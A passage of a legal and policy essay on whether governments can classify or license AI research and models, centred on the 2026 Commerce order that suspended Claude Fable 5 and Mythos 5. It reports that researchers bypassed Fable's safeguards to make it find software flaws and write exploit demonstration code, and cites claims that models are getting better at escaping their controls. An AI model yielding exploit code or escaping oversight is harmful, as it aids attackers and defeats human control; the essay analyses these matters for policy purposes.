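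The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives the government more to cite, but it probably would not meet this test. It was a break-in at one company, and an official would still have to connect a particular unpublished paper to a much larger disaster. Classification can also make leaks harder to prosecute, because a prosecutor may have to reveal more secrets in court to prove that the leaked one mattered.

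Licensing is more likely to survive in court. Courts accept some permit systems if the standards are clear and the safeguards resemble those in *Freedman*, the film censorship case. They have also often upheld rules aimed at what software does. In 2008, for example, an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor argued that code was speech, but the judge refused to dismiss the charges.

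Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to support restrictions on models that might help someone make a biological weapon. In that case the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach designated terrorist groups even peaceful ways of settling disputes, without proof that an attack was imminent. The precedent is less helpful than they suggest, because it concerned help given directly to known groups and left people free to speak independently on the same subjects. A scientist who publishes a model for everyone is not working with a terrorist group, though such a group might download it.

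Mark and Scher use the Atomic Energy Act mainly as a model for Congress. It shows that a statute can give an agency power over private and academic research and, as in the 1954 version, also provide for release. They think Congress would need to pass a new statute, because the Supreme Court now requires clear authorisation before an agency regulates a matter of major economic or political importance. They conclude that research classification is a sound policy but rests legally on "unsteady footing", though their analysis supports the legal judgement better than the policy one.

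An agency might also be too slow. A significant federal rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 60 in public comment and 90 in a final review, or about eight months. By then, by 2026 estimates, developers may have published open weights as capable as the closed model that prompted the rule. Collecting the same information from ten or more companies needs separate approval, and the stages that Mark and Scher list for this add another 268 days. They want Congress to waive many of these steps. That would save time, but outside scientists can use the public comment period to point out that a definition covers harmless work.

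### The export rule of 2025

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, to most countries. The rule exempted any model whose weights the developer had published, following ordinary export law, which does not restrict published information. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send unpublished weights to a customer in India, but not to publish them for anyone to download.

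The Trump administration announced in May that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the administration's complaint that the rule "stifled American innovation". The rule also capped chip exports country by country, so the withdrawal does not show that officials objected to controlling model weights.

In July the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged developers to publish model weights. It argued that start-ups and academics could build on open models, and that American ones might become a world standard. The plan left developers to decide whether to release their models, and asked government experts to test powerful models for national security risks.

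### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company by letter to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed the letter. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm note, called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

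The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) gives the government's account as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when the company refused. He also said that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. It warned that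 applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases.

Anthropic later tested this claim. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If so, attackers could get elsewhere almost everything that blocking Fable denied them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government did not publish evidence against it.

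On 26 June officials let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote on 30 June that a licence was "no longer required". Access returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributed the decision to Anthropic's security commitments. The company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release.

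These promises were only partly voluntary, because Anthropic made them while two of its main products depended on the government's permission. OpenAI was in a similar position over its limited release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the resulting system as ad hoc. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary cooperation on testing and, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, had stated that approval before release was not required. Ten days later the government imposed that requirement on a single company.

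### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence. It had often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China. Just Security noted that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. In it, Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the ban to all foreign nationals.

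Rozenshtein separates three things the government might control. A model's weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself, but ordinary users never receive them. Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build, for example, a cyber weapon. The government restricted access to the running model, which is the hardest of the three to call an export.

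Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but Harvard Law Review notes that officials have long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The rules also exclude giving object code to a foreigner in the country, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The government's best reply is that foreign users could distil Fable into a model of their own. However, distillation takes huge numbers of questions, and a company can look for these without cutting off a foreign student who asks for help with an essay.

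The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the models and their answers were informational materials, which another export law protects. The government lifted the order a week later, which left a court much less reason to rule on it. Much the same had happened in the disputes over Morland's article and Bernstein's software.

Congress has considered clearer powers. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Lieu argues for the bill in his congressional office's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch*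 (2026), saying that models are getting better at escaping their controls. A power to shut down a system that is doing damage is easier to defend than a power to stop publication, because a judge can look at what the system has done.

### Laws that require disclosure

Other laws make AI companies reveal more. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to issue a report when they release a new model. They must report a serious safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not punish employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the training process, but exempts developers of many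 open-weight models from some of that documentation.

These laws address a complaint that critics of atomic secrecy had made for decades, that officials could hide their own misconduct by marking it secret. A company can similarly hide a dangerous test result by calling it a trade secret. SB 53 allows companies to redact trade secrets and national security information from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why. They don't have to publish model weights or training methods, so a state can require openness about risks while a company keeps its technology private.

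A federal classification law could disrupt this arrangement. If officials classified the details of a dangerous model, an engineer who reported the model to California might be disclosing a federal secret to people without clearances. Congress would have to give such employees a lawful way to complain, ideally to someone outside the agency that classified the information.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

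*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. Those that discuss secrecy are mostly doubtful about it. One concluded from Soviet spying that rival AI teams would stay close behind a laboratory even if it were as secure as Los Alamos. Another warned that secrecy damages the trust governments need to cooperate.

In 1946 the American government already held most of the secrets it wanted to protect, and had employed many of the people who knew them. Today AI companies hold the equivalent knowledge, and universities and foreign competitors also have much of it. Before officials could classify a company's methods, they would have to learn what they were and understand them well enough to judge which were dangerous.

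Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to uranium. Training a leading model takes a great many of them, and few companies can make the best ones, so several of the works that Hatz reviews propose controlling chips instead of ideas. Opponents of atomic secrecy similarly proposed controlling materials. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, but one study of arms control argues that verifying an AI treaty could be manageable if inspectors concentrated on hardware.

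The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons fails for copying because copied weights, unlike a stolen bomb design, are a finished product. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. The case for controlling weights is therefore stronger than the case for controlling most bomb data, but controls on chips become much less effective once weights are public.

The size of the field is the greatest obstacle to reviewing papers. The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography covered a very small field, but NeurIPS, one of the large AI conferences, received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025. If an expert with a security clearance needed a day to review each one, that conference alone would require about 90 full-time reviewers. A government could afford to pay them, but it would have more trouble finding 90 people who could recognise a dangerous new method and preferred reviewing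 papers to writing them.

People also disagree far more about the danger of AI than they did about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz thinks the analogy is useful despite such differences, because people can learn from a policy even if it would fail for AI. That is a fair reason to study the Atomic Energy Act, but it gives Congress little reason to copy it.

### The civil liberties objection and narrower rules

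A born-secret rule for AI would be much harder to obey than the original rule for nuclear research. A physicist in 1946 could usually tell whether her work concerned bombs or fissionable material. A student who finds a faster way to train neural networks may intend it for medical scans, but the same method could train a model that attacks computers. A law that covered every method that might make a dangerous model cheaper would cover a large part of computer science.

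Such a law would also heavily restrict foreign researchers, who usually cannot get an American clearance. The Fable order showed how this might work, since it barred some of Anthropic's own staff from the model. Rozenshtein points out that the barred staff could include people needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

Officials might also use a vague power against companies they dislike. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. When the export order arrived, the two sides were still in court over the Pentagon's related decision to label the company a supply chain risk. The government reportedly did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. This does not prove that officials acted out of spite, and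 Amazon's report gave them a security reason. But they had published no criteria, so outsiders could not check whether they had treated Anthropic like its competitors.

Supporters of restriction can reply that these objections apply to broad or secret rules. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in a statute. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that such decisions draw on outside experts' assessments and include protection against political favouritism. Congress could limit the power to models shown by a published test to have dangerous abilities. It could also require officials to justify any delay to a judge within days and to compare a model with those already available, a comparison that might have spared Fable.

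A law like this would restrict model weights and access to models but not research papers. It would answer most of the civil liberties objection and satisfy most people who mainly fear that a model will be stolen or misused. It would do little to reassure those who think the greatest danger is a published idea that lets many people train such a model themselves.
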